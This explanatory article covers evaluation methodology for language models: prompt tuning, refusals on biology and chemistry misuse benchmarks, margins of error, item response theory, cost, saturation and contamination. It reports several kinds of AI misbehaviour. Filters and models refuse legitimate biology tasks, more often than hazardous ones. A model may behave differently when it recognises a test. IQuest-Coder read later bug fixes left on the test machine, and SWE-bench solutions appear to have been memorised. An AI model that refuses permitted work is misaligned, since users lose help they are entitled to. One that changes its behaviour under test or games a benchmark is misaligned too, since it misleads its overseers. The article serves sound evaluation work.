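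Strong elicitation means testing different instructions, raising the thinking budget, allowing several attempts and supplying the tools that a determined user would have. It can also overstate a model's accuracy by fitting the prompt to the particular items. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on 50 items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. If the scores vary independently, the best of the twenty will be about 73% on average. In practice the scores are partly correlated because the evaluator uses the same items for every prompt, but the highest score will still tend to be too high.

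The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the items into three groups:

- two to five items for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

A 200-item benchmark might be split into sets of 5, 145 and 50 items. These proportions are only a starting point, and an evaluator can reserve a larger share of a very large benchmark for the final score. They work poorly for a small specialist test such as SecureBio's 100 questions on dangerous pathogens, because a final score based on 20 or 30 items has a wide margin of error. An evaluator could instead tune on similar public questions and save the entire private set for the final score.

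### The US draft guidance

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary draft US guidance on many of these choices. CAISI, part of NIST, released it on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language technology site, evaluators following the draft should document settings such as temperature and thinking budget. The draft also includes an example limit of 500,000 weighted tokens on an agent's total reading and writing (a token is a short piece of text). A limit like this stops one model from beating another just by using far more computing power.

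The draft concentrates on capability, but in comments to NIST, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that reliability should be a separate objective. Two models can both average 70% if one always answers the same 70% of items correctly and the other has a 70% chance of answering each item correctly. A user could learn which tasks to trust the first model with, but could not be sure that the second would get any given task right.

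NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and the International Network was still citing the draft in July 2026. On 24 November 2026 the centre released a separate draft for comment, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

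The International Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft, and the centre hosted the December 2025 meeting at which members reached a preliminary consensus. The extensive agreement between the two documents is therefore not independent confirmation that the advice is right.

### Refusals

If the harness marks refusals as wrong, the score measures the developer's policy as well as the model's knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, refusing a question scores lower on average than guessing at random.

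A refusal may come from the provider's filter rather than the model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks before they reached the model, while the model itself declined only 4%. An evaluator using the same model without the filter could therefore get a much higher score.

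Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. LatchBio attributes this to the filters reacting to words such as "pathogen", which the hazardous tasks mostly avoided. That would also help explain why some models refused so many of SecureBio's questions about dangerous pathogens.

Models refuse much less in other subjects. Scale AI and CAISSI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models answered most of the questions, even when they identified the possible harmful use. Evaluators therefore have to count refusals on each benchmark instead of applying a standard correction.

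The simplest remedy is to report refusals separately. Suppose Model A refuses 30 of 100 short-answer items and gets 49 of the other 70 right, while Model B answers everything and gets 55 right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items refused | 30% | 0% |
| Score with refusals marked wrong | 49% | 55% |
| Score on answered items only | 70% | 55% |
| Possible score if it had answered everything | 49–79% | 55% |

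Model B leads if refusals count as wrong, but Model A leads if they are left out. A fairer comparison uses only the 70 items that both models answered. If Model B got 42 of those (60%) right, Model A did better on them. The data don't show which model knows more about the other 30, which may well be the most dangerous questions in the set.

Developers can test a version of the model that they have trained to refuse less, often called a helpful-only version. This comes closer to showing what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to use one. The different training may also slightly change what the model can do, which evaluators can check by running both this version and the public one on harmless questions. They should still test the public version for misuse, because only that test shows how well the safeguards work.

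A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and answer differently from the way it would in ordinary use.

### What to report and how to spot a faulty run

Besides the eight settings in the first table, a useful report states:

- the version of the benchmark, how many items the evaluator ran and why any are missing
- the exact version of the model and the dates of the run
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
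- separate counts of refusals, blank replies and answers that the harness couldn't read
- which settings the evaluator tried and rejected, and which items were used for tuning
- how often the marking model agreed with human markers on a sample
- what changed, and why, if the evaluator later revises a published score

TNW describes a case where following the last point would have helped. *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard maths benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Each change may have a good reason, but readers can't judge that without an explanation.

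The International Network recommends starting with a small run and reading the model's actual replies, especially the failures, before paying for a full one. Several warning signs are easy to check for:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Replies stop in mid-sentence or have no final answer | The limit on length is too low. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA-Diamond properly |
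| The harness can't read many of the answers | The model writes its answers in a format that the harness doesn't expect |
| A multiple-choice score is well below the level of guessing | Refusals, blank replies or unreadable answers |
| The score drops suddenly from an earlier run or the developer's own figure | A faulty provider, a changed setting or a new filter |
| The score is the same at every thinking budget, and isn't close to 100% | The setting isn't reaching the model, as Epoch AI found with gpt-oss on one provider |
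| A small model beats much larger ones | The model has found the answers. IQuest-Coder did well on SWE-bench by reading the later bug fixes, which were still on the test computer |

Once evaluators find a fault, they should rerun only the affected items, under a rule they set in advance. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right. If evaluators rerun the 40 it got wrong and it gets 10 of them right the second time, its score rises to 70%, even though nothing was broken. The model might also have got some of the other 60 wrong on a second attempt, but those items were not rerun.

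## Calculating the score, its margin of error and the cost of a run

A model's score would have been slightly different if the benchmark's writers had picked other questions, or if the model had answered the same questions a second time. The margin of error estimates how much the score is likely to vary for these reasons. Without it, nobody can tell whether a new model scored higher than the last one because it is better or by chance.

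### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a model can answer a share *p* of all the questions of a certain kind. On a randomly chosen question it earns a 1 with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise. The variance of that mark, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent marks divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the *standard error*:

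standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The true *p* is unknown, so evaluators use the model's score in its place. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the usual margin of error is ±1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of items next to every score.

The July 2026 version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 279), or 3.0 points, and the margin is about ±6 points. Only 107 of the questions need no image, and a score of 50% on those has a margin of a little over ±9 points. The margins for some of the benchmarks in earlier sections are:

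| Benchmark | Items | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text questions only | 107 | ±9.5 points | ±5.7 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | ±7.0 | ±4.2 |
| VCT, all questions | 279 | ±5.9 | ±3.5 |
| WMDP, biology section | 1,273 | ±2.7 | ±1.6 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items, which is expensive when each one needs a virologist.

The formula stops working when a test is very small or a score is close to 0% or 100%. In Reflection AI's comparison of open models, three models passed every completed attempt at ten DNA-design tasks from ABC-Bench. The formula gives them a standard error of zero, but a model that fails one such task in four would have a 6% chance of passing all ten (0.75¹⁰).

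### Beam's score on part of a test

Beam scored 52% on VCT in Reflection AI's November 2026 report, on the 107 text questions alone. By the formula above, its true score on questions like these could easily be anywhere from 43% to 61%. The best of the 13 models in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, well inside that range.

Comparing Beam's 52% with another model's score on all 279 questions would be a different kind of mistake, and the margin of error doesn't cover it. The margin allows for the luck of a random draw, but the 107 questions aren't a random draw from the 279. They are the ones that don't test whether a model can read an image. Beam's score on the whole test would depend mostly on the questions it never saw:

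| Score on the 172 image questions | Score on all 279 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 60% | 57% |

Reflection AI likewise warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full benchmark. A fair comparison with another model requires recalculating that model's score on the same 107 questions, which can't be done from a published total without the marks for each question. The experts' baseline also has to come from the same questions, so Reflection AI used the experts' score on the text questions alone.

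### Repeated runs and related questions

Reflection AI ran each question three times, for a total of 321 attempts. Three attempts at one question give less information than three different questions. For example, a model that doesn't know how a certain virus behaves in culture will probably fail all three times. Putting 321 into the formula would therefore shrink Beam's margin too much, from ±9.5 points to ±5.5.

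Repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model's own inconsistency. They do nothing about the choice of questions. Miller works through an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. Running every question *K* times then multiplies the variance of the score by:

(1 + 2/*K*) / 3

Two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. On the full VCT, a margin of ±5.9 points would fall to ±4.1 with four runs and could never fall below ±3.4. Beam's three runs would reduce its margin to about ±7.

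It is still worth running a benchmark several times. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers who ran each task five times ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its guidance instead of an optional setting.

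Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise, as some evaluators try to do. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at the normal temperature will always get it right at a temperature of zero, and one that gets it right 40% of the time will always get it wrong. The answers vary less, but the score may now measure something else. In one of Miller's examples, the same model averages 67% at the normal temperature and gets 75% at zero.

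Questions that share material cause a problem similar to the one caused by repeated runs. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between marks within each group. For an Anthropic model on DROP, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

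Beam scored 37.9% on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test with 96 questions in 46 scenarios. Ignoring the repeated runs, the margin of error is about ±10 points if the questions are independent, but it could reach ±14 or a little more if a model tends to get all the questions in a scenario right or all of them wrong. A misuse benchmark with 20 items on one fact would also have a wider margin than if its items were independent.

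Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If that holds generally, the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

None of these calculations accounts for marking errors. If a marking model accepts all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a model that answers 50% of items correctly will score 55%. Adding more items will narrow the margin of error but won't correct the score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that running statistical tests on a marking model's raw scores is the most dangerous of the common choices. It recommends tests that correct for the marking model's bias, which evaluators can estimate by having people mark some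 of the same answers.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models take GPQA-Diamond. Model A gets 158 of the 198 questions right (79.8%) and Model B gets 168 (84.8%), a gap of 5.1 points. If evaluators treat the scores as two separate samples, they combine the standard errors like this:

√(2.85² + 2.55²) = 3.8 points

The gap is then only 1.3 standard errors. By convention, a difference must be about two standard errors to count as statistically significant, so Model B's lead could well be luck.

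But the models answered the same questions, so the separate-samples method throws away useful information. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from whether the benchmark happens to contain hard questions, and a hard set would have lowered both scores. Suppose the question-by-question results are:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 153 | 5 |
| Model A wrong | 15 | 25 |

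The models did equally well on 178 questions, which therefore tell us nothing about which is better. They differed on 20, and Model B won 15 of those. A *paired comparison* gives each question a difference of +1, −1 or 0 and calculates the standard error of the average difference. With *d* for the share of questions on which the models differ and *g* for the gap:

standard error = √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*) = √((0.101 − 0.0026) / 198) = 2.2 points

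The gap is now about 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 9.4 points. A simple count of wins leads to the same conclusion. If both models were equally likely to win each of the 20 questions, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how many questions the models differ on. If they had differed on 50 questions and Model B had been right on 30 of them, their totals would still be 158 and 168, but the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. Readers therefore can't make a paired comparison from published percentages alone. They need either the marks for each question or the number of questions each model got right and the other got wrong. Developers could publish those two counts even for a secret benchmark without revealing any questions.

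Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because pairing needs no extra runs. If the two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5 and don't vary from run to run, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

 Miller gives the reduction as a third, but his own formula gives half.

Pairing also reduces the number of questions an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap between models like these, from about 900 to about 310. Even with pairing, an evaluator using GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions will often miss a gap of that size.

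### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST released in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes two meanings of a percentage score. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on exactly the items in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is expected performance on the wider population of similar items.

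Suppose Model A gives the same answers on every run of GPQA-Diamond, and 158 of the 198 are correct. Its benchmark accuracy is 79.8% with no uncertainty, because another run would produce the same score. Its generalised accuracy still has a margin of ±5.6 points, because it might answer more or fewer questions correctly on another set of 198 of the same kind.

The simple formula is right for generalised accuracy but gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalised accuracy. In each of these pairs, one model is better at those 198 questions, but there is too little evidence to conclude that it is better at graduate-level science.

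Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether an update has broken something. Generalised accuracy is more relevant to misuse, since an attacker won't ask the exact questions in the benchmark. But generalised accuracy covers only questions that the same writers might have produced in the same way. The WMDP team removed its most sensitive biology questions, so a score on the remaining 1,273 doesn't measure how well a model answers questions of that kind, even if the margin of error is very narrow.

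Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model*, a standard method in other sciences that AI evaluators rarely use. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) has a compact example. Several language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, and the analysis used this equation:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β(model) + γ(question) + *r*(paper)

Here *p* is the probability that a response counts as a 1. The left-hand side converts *p* to a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 1.4. α is a starting level, and β and γ are adjustments for the model and question. These are fixed effects, meaning the analysis estimates each one separately. *r* is a random effect, meaning the analysis treats the difficulty of the 200 papers as draws from a bell curve. The method is called "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect.

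Because the analysis estimates everything together, it uses all the models' results to estimate how hard each item is and adjusts for this when estimating each model's performance. For generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, NIST shows that the mixed model gives similar scores to the simpler methods but narrower margins of error. The mixed model relies on more assumptions, such as the bell curve, and the extra precision is real only if they roughly hold. Evaluators can check some of them against the data.

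*Beyond State-of-the-Art* also corrects for making several comparisons at once, which matters in a large ranking. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about four false differences.

### What the 22 models found difficult

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual set based on MMLU). On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. A model's total score therefore depends partly on how many chemistry questions the benchmark includes.

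The question writers labelled each GPQA question as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level, but these labels poorly predicted how hard the questions were for the models. The typical difficulty was almost the same at all three levels, and difficulty varied most among the hard undergraduate questions. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for models and for people, or that the writers misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either way, a misuse benchmark question that seems advanced to its writer may not be hard for a model.

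The method can also distinguish steady from erratic performance. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The table questions varied widely in difficulty, more than the logic questions did, but the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question. Repeated runs would therefore narrow the margin of error more on the logic task, while the table task has a greater need for extra questions.

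### Item response theory

*Item response theory* is a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. It came from human exams, and it is closely related to the mixed models above. Its basic formula for the probability of a correct answer is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The test-taker's ability is *θ* and the item's difficulty is *b*, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. Two items with a difficulty of 1 show the effect:

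| Ability of the model | Item with *a* = 1 | Item with *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

The second item is much better at separating a model of ability 0 from one of ability 2, but it is nearly useless for comparing models of ability 3 and 4, since both will almost certainly get it right. A negative value of *a* means that stronger models do worse on the item, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key, as described in the section on writing questions. For multiple-choice items, evaluators can set a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses.

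Once evaluators know how difficult the items are, they can estimate a model's ability without running all of them, much as a computerised school test can grade a pupil on a few well-chosen questions. (The same mathematics can also link an old benchmark to a new one.)

### Estimating a full score from a small subset

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory to estimate a model's score on all 14,000 or so MMLU questions from just 100 of them. Their procedure has five steps:

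1. Collect the marks of models that have already taken the whole test. They had 395 models and used three-quarters of them for this.
2. Estimate the difficulty of each item and the abilities it requires. Their version allows for several kinds of ability.
3. Sort the items into 100 groups with similar properties. Choose one item from each group, and give it a weight that reflects the size of the group.
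4. Run the new model on the 100 chosen items and estimate its abilities from the answers.
5. Use the formula to predict its chance of success on every other item, then combine the predictions with the real marks.

Suppose the new model gets 62 of the 100 items right and the formula predicts an average of 58% on the other 13,900. The estimated score is (62 + 8,062) / 14,000, or 58.0%. More than 99% of this estimate comes from the formula's predictions, so it will be badly wrong if the formula doesn't fit the new model. Polo and colleagues therefore combine the estimate with the weighted score on the 100 items.

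On recent models, the estimates missed the true MMLU score by an average of 1.9 points. In a test on a random selection of models, the error stayed within 4 points for all but one very weak model. A random sample of 100 questions would miss by about 4 points on average for a model scoring near 50%, so the method roughly halves the error. It did almost as well on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, coding and finance. A cruder method, which grouped items by which models got them right, did noticeably worse on these specialised models.

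Later tests have been less favourable. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using at least 84 models for each. They first learned from a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the rest. Then they made the task more realistic by learning from the weakest half and predicting the strongest 30%, since developers usually want to test a model that is better than the earlier ones. The average errors with 50 items were:

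| Method | Error on similar models | Error on stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory blended with a weighted score, as in *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression, which estimates how marks on the sample relate to the full score, was one of the best methods for models similar to those it was fitted on and among the worst for stronger ones. It was fitted only on weak models, and the patterns it found did not hold for stronger ones. Item response theory lost less accuracy on the stronger models, but it was no longer better than a plain random sample.

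The method in the last row still worked because it uses the real marks to correct its predictions. Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 items from a 1,000-item benchmark. Earlier models' results suggest it should have got 58% on those 50 and 55% on the rest, so the sample was about three points too easy. The method lowers the estimate to about 57%. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but not biased. Zhang and colleagues recommend this method, but its advantage for stronger models had almost disappeared with 200 items.

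They also say that a random sample twice as large beats every method, even for similar models, but their averages don't quite support this. The random sample was off by 3.3 points with 100 items, while the best method was off by 2.7 with only 50. The claim does hold for stronger models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and at least 4.0 points for every method with 50.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that subsets of questions chosen with item response theory tracked average scores fairly well but had much larger standard errors than the full tests. The subsets also put more pairs of models in the wrong order, especially among the better models.

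Running fewer tasks would help most with agent tests, since one task can take a long time. *cua-speedrun* (2026) estimated scores on OSWorld, a test of models that operate a computer, from 32 of its 295 tasks. A method inspired by item response theory had an average error of 8.1 points, worse than the 6.0 from a random sample. Sampling evenly across easy and hard tasks reduced the error to 5.1, and the best method reduced it to 4.4. The data covered only nine models, which is very few for estimating the difficulty of 295 tasks.

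*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the typical error was below 15% of the true score. If the true score is 60%, a 15% error is 9 points, which is enough to hide most differences between leading models.

Small subsets are useful for a developer who tests the same model every day during training and only needs to notice a sudden change. They are a poor basis for deciding whether a new, stronger model needs safeguards, because the predictions are least reliable for such models. Subsets also save little on most misuse benchmarks, which are already small.

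### What a run costs

Model providers charge by the token, and usually charge more for text that the model writes than for text it reads. Suppose a provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An evaluator runs WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, with 300 tokens of input and 2,000 of output for each:

- input: 1,273 × 300 = 381,900 tokens, or $1.53
- output: 1,273 × 2,000 = 2,546,000 tokens, or $50.92

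The total is about $52, or four cents per question. Nearly all of it pays for the model's reasoning, so the thinking budget affects the cost far more than the length of the questions does. The run would cost less than $2 if the model wrote only a few tokens per answer, and about $511 if it wrote 20,000.

At these prices, repeating runs is a much cheaper way to reduce the variance of a score than adding questions. At the $800 per accepted item assumed earlier, doubling the size of the 279-question virology test would cost about $223,000 and halve the variance. In Miller's example, running the existing questions four times would have the same effect, and at four cents a question, the three extra runs would cost about $34. New questions are worth the money only when more runs would barely reduce the variance further, or when the benchmark leaves out something important.

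Harder tests can cost far more. Epoch AI has a set of 68 open mathematics problems that cost up to $300 each to run, so one pass could cost $20,400, nearly 400 times as much as the WMDP run, because a model may work longer on each problem. Large collections of easier questions can also be expensive. Polo and colleagues put the cost of running one model through HELM, a broad set of language tests, at over $10,000.

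*The Price of Progress* (November 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a model that matched this year's score on the $52 run would cost about $5 to $10 to test next year. The estimates vary with the level of performance, from a factor of about 1.7 a year for the weakest models to almost 32 for stronger ones.

Evaluators who test each new leading model don't necessarily see these savings, because they keep moving to models that may cost more to run. ARC Prize's plain-harness run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000. *The Price of Progress* finds that on some benchmarks a significant part of the apparent progress comes from using more expensive models. If last year's model scored 60% for $50 and this year's scores 75% for $500, much of the gain may come from the larger budget. Running both models at the same cost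 would better measure how much the technology has improved. The $500 result still matters for assessing misuse, because a determined attacker might pay that much.

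## Telling when a benchmark has stopped working

A benchmark that compared models well when it was new can stop doing so in three ways. The first is *saturation*, when the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. The second is *contamination*, when a model has seen the items or answers in training, so a high score partly reflects memory. The third is that old faults, such as errors in the answer key, start to matter once scores are high.

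Saturation, contamination and errors in the benchmark can each leave the leading models with similar scores, so it is easy to mistake one problem for another and choose the wrong fix. A saturated benchmark needs harder items or more items, a contaminated one needs new items, and a faulty one needs its errors corrected.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call it stagnation. In that case, the models may all lack the same ability, and a new kind of model could pull ahead. In June 2026 slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example.

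Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the usual formula, but use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so a test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. They did this because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and these would hardly ever count as saturated under the usual formula.

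This adjustment has a large effect. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-item test and the fifth scores 88%, the adjusted standard error is 9.5 points and the index is high, at 0.84. With the real number of items, the standard error is 2.1 points and the index is low, at 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real number of items for the benchmarks in their data, only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of five, although their order barely changed. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

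The index has two other weaknesses. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models all scored 30% would count as saturated, when the models may only be stagnating. It also doesn't account for the models having answered the same items, which would allow a paired comparison that could separate some models the index treats as tied.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' own reports, and recorded 14 properties of each. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, or 48%. The main results for individual properties were:

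| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 54.5% of those over five years old |
| Size | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
| Who wrote the items | Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age |
| Answer format | No meaningful difference between closed and open answers |
| Language | Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average |
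| Private test set | No meaningful difference from public benchmarks |

The paper describes age as a strong predictor. The trend in the table isn't statistically significant, but age has one of the most consistent effects when the analysis considers all the properties together. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores are identical. The result on expert curation is the most interesting for anyone planning a benchmark, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so the paper can't fully separate the effect of curation from that of age.

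If a saturated benchmark has sound items that cover the ability well, five models scoring near 100% probably have that ability. The evaluator can then keep the benchmark as a quick check that new models haven't got worse, and use a harder one to compare models.

Changing the marking rule takes less work than writing harder items, but it adds less information than it seems to. On Humanity's First Exam, where the five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, Kelly and colleagues also required consistent success across families of four related prompts. The same models then scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Much of that wider spread comes from requiring four successes instead of one. If failures were independent, a model with a 96% success rate would get four in a row right 85% of the time, and one with a 98% rate would do so 92% of the time. The stricter rule widens the margin of error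 as well as the gap between models. The stricter score is still worth reporting because a user may need a model that never fails.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. A simple rule might be to stop using it for rankings once a paired comparison fails to separate the best and fifth-best models. Deciding in advance matters more when a regulation names specific benchmarks because, as Akhtar and Reuel point out, officials often can't update such lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

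### Why private test sets didn't last longer

The result on private test sets is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be from about 7% to 93%. The paper's advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sensible, but the data can't show that secrecy has no effect on how long a benchmark lasts.

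Even a much larger sample wouldn't show that contamination is harmless. Two benchmarks on which the top five models all score between 94% and 96% would have the same saturation index, even if the models can do the tasks on one but have memorised the answers to the other and would score 60% on new questions of the same kind. If only one of the five models had seen the answers, it would score higher than the others and the index would fall, so contamination would make the benchmark look less saturated.

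A private test set will also saturate once models can do what it tests, but a high score on it is much less likely to come from memorized answers.

### How evaluators detect contamination

Benchmark builders often put a canary string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. This filter misses copies without the string, such as a forum post that quotes ten of the questions. If a finished model can reproduce the string, some text containing it was probably in the training data, but failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the benchmark was absent.

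A twin test is a set of newly written items of the same kind as the originals. If a model scores 85% on 200 original items and 75% on 200 new ones, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But the new items may be harder, which evaluators can check by testing older models that finished training before the benchmark came out. If those models score only two points lower on the new items, about eight of the ten points need another explanation, and the obvious one is that the newer model memorized some of the original items.

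A recent case shows why that check matters. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, OpenAI's model scored 100% on a test of exploiting software weaknesses but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical weaknesses. Some of the 61-point drop may well be due to the model remembering those weaknesses, but the rebuilt version could also be harder. The two scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

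Evaluators can also check the probabilities a language model gives to each next word. These are higher for text the model has memorised than for the same content in other words, so unusually high probabilities for the exact wording of the items suggest that the model has seen them before. The order of the items offers a cleaner test. If a model has never seen the benchmark file, the published order should be no more likely than a random one, and there is only a 1% chance that it will get a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. Both tests require the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

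A private question set makes much of this checking unnecessary, and can also reveal contamination in a public set. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this reason, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, its developer may have tuned it to the public set, even unintentionally. However, each test on a developer's own computers gives the developer the questions, so a private set becomes less private with use.

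NIST now offers to hold private datasets for others. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026, data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task and learn how leading models perform on it (NIST, 2026). Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

NIST's AI model evaluation programme started with three tests and results from one model, so it could not yet compare models. The tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against drawing broad conclusions from so few tasks. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests in four phases, with enough security for sensitive but unclassified government information. The programme could then suit some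 misuse questions that are too risky to publish but don't need a classified system.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both contaminated items and faulty marking. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses reports of real bugs from 12 public software projects. A model is given a bug report and the code, and succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests, which it can't see. Many of the tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

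By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a subsequent audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. In one task, a fix could pass only if it included a function with a particular name that was not in the bug report. Other tests checked for features the task had not specified. One test covered three bugs, although the model had been told about only one of them.

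The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were close to impossible to pass fairly. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, so the leading score of 80.9% was already close to the practical maximum.

The faults also helped expose the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included details from a later version of the software. On a 500-item benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain. This doesn't prove that the gain came from those tasks, but memorization could easily produce a gain of that size.

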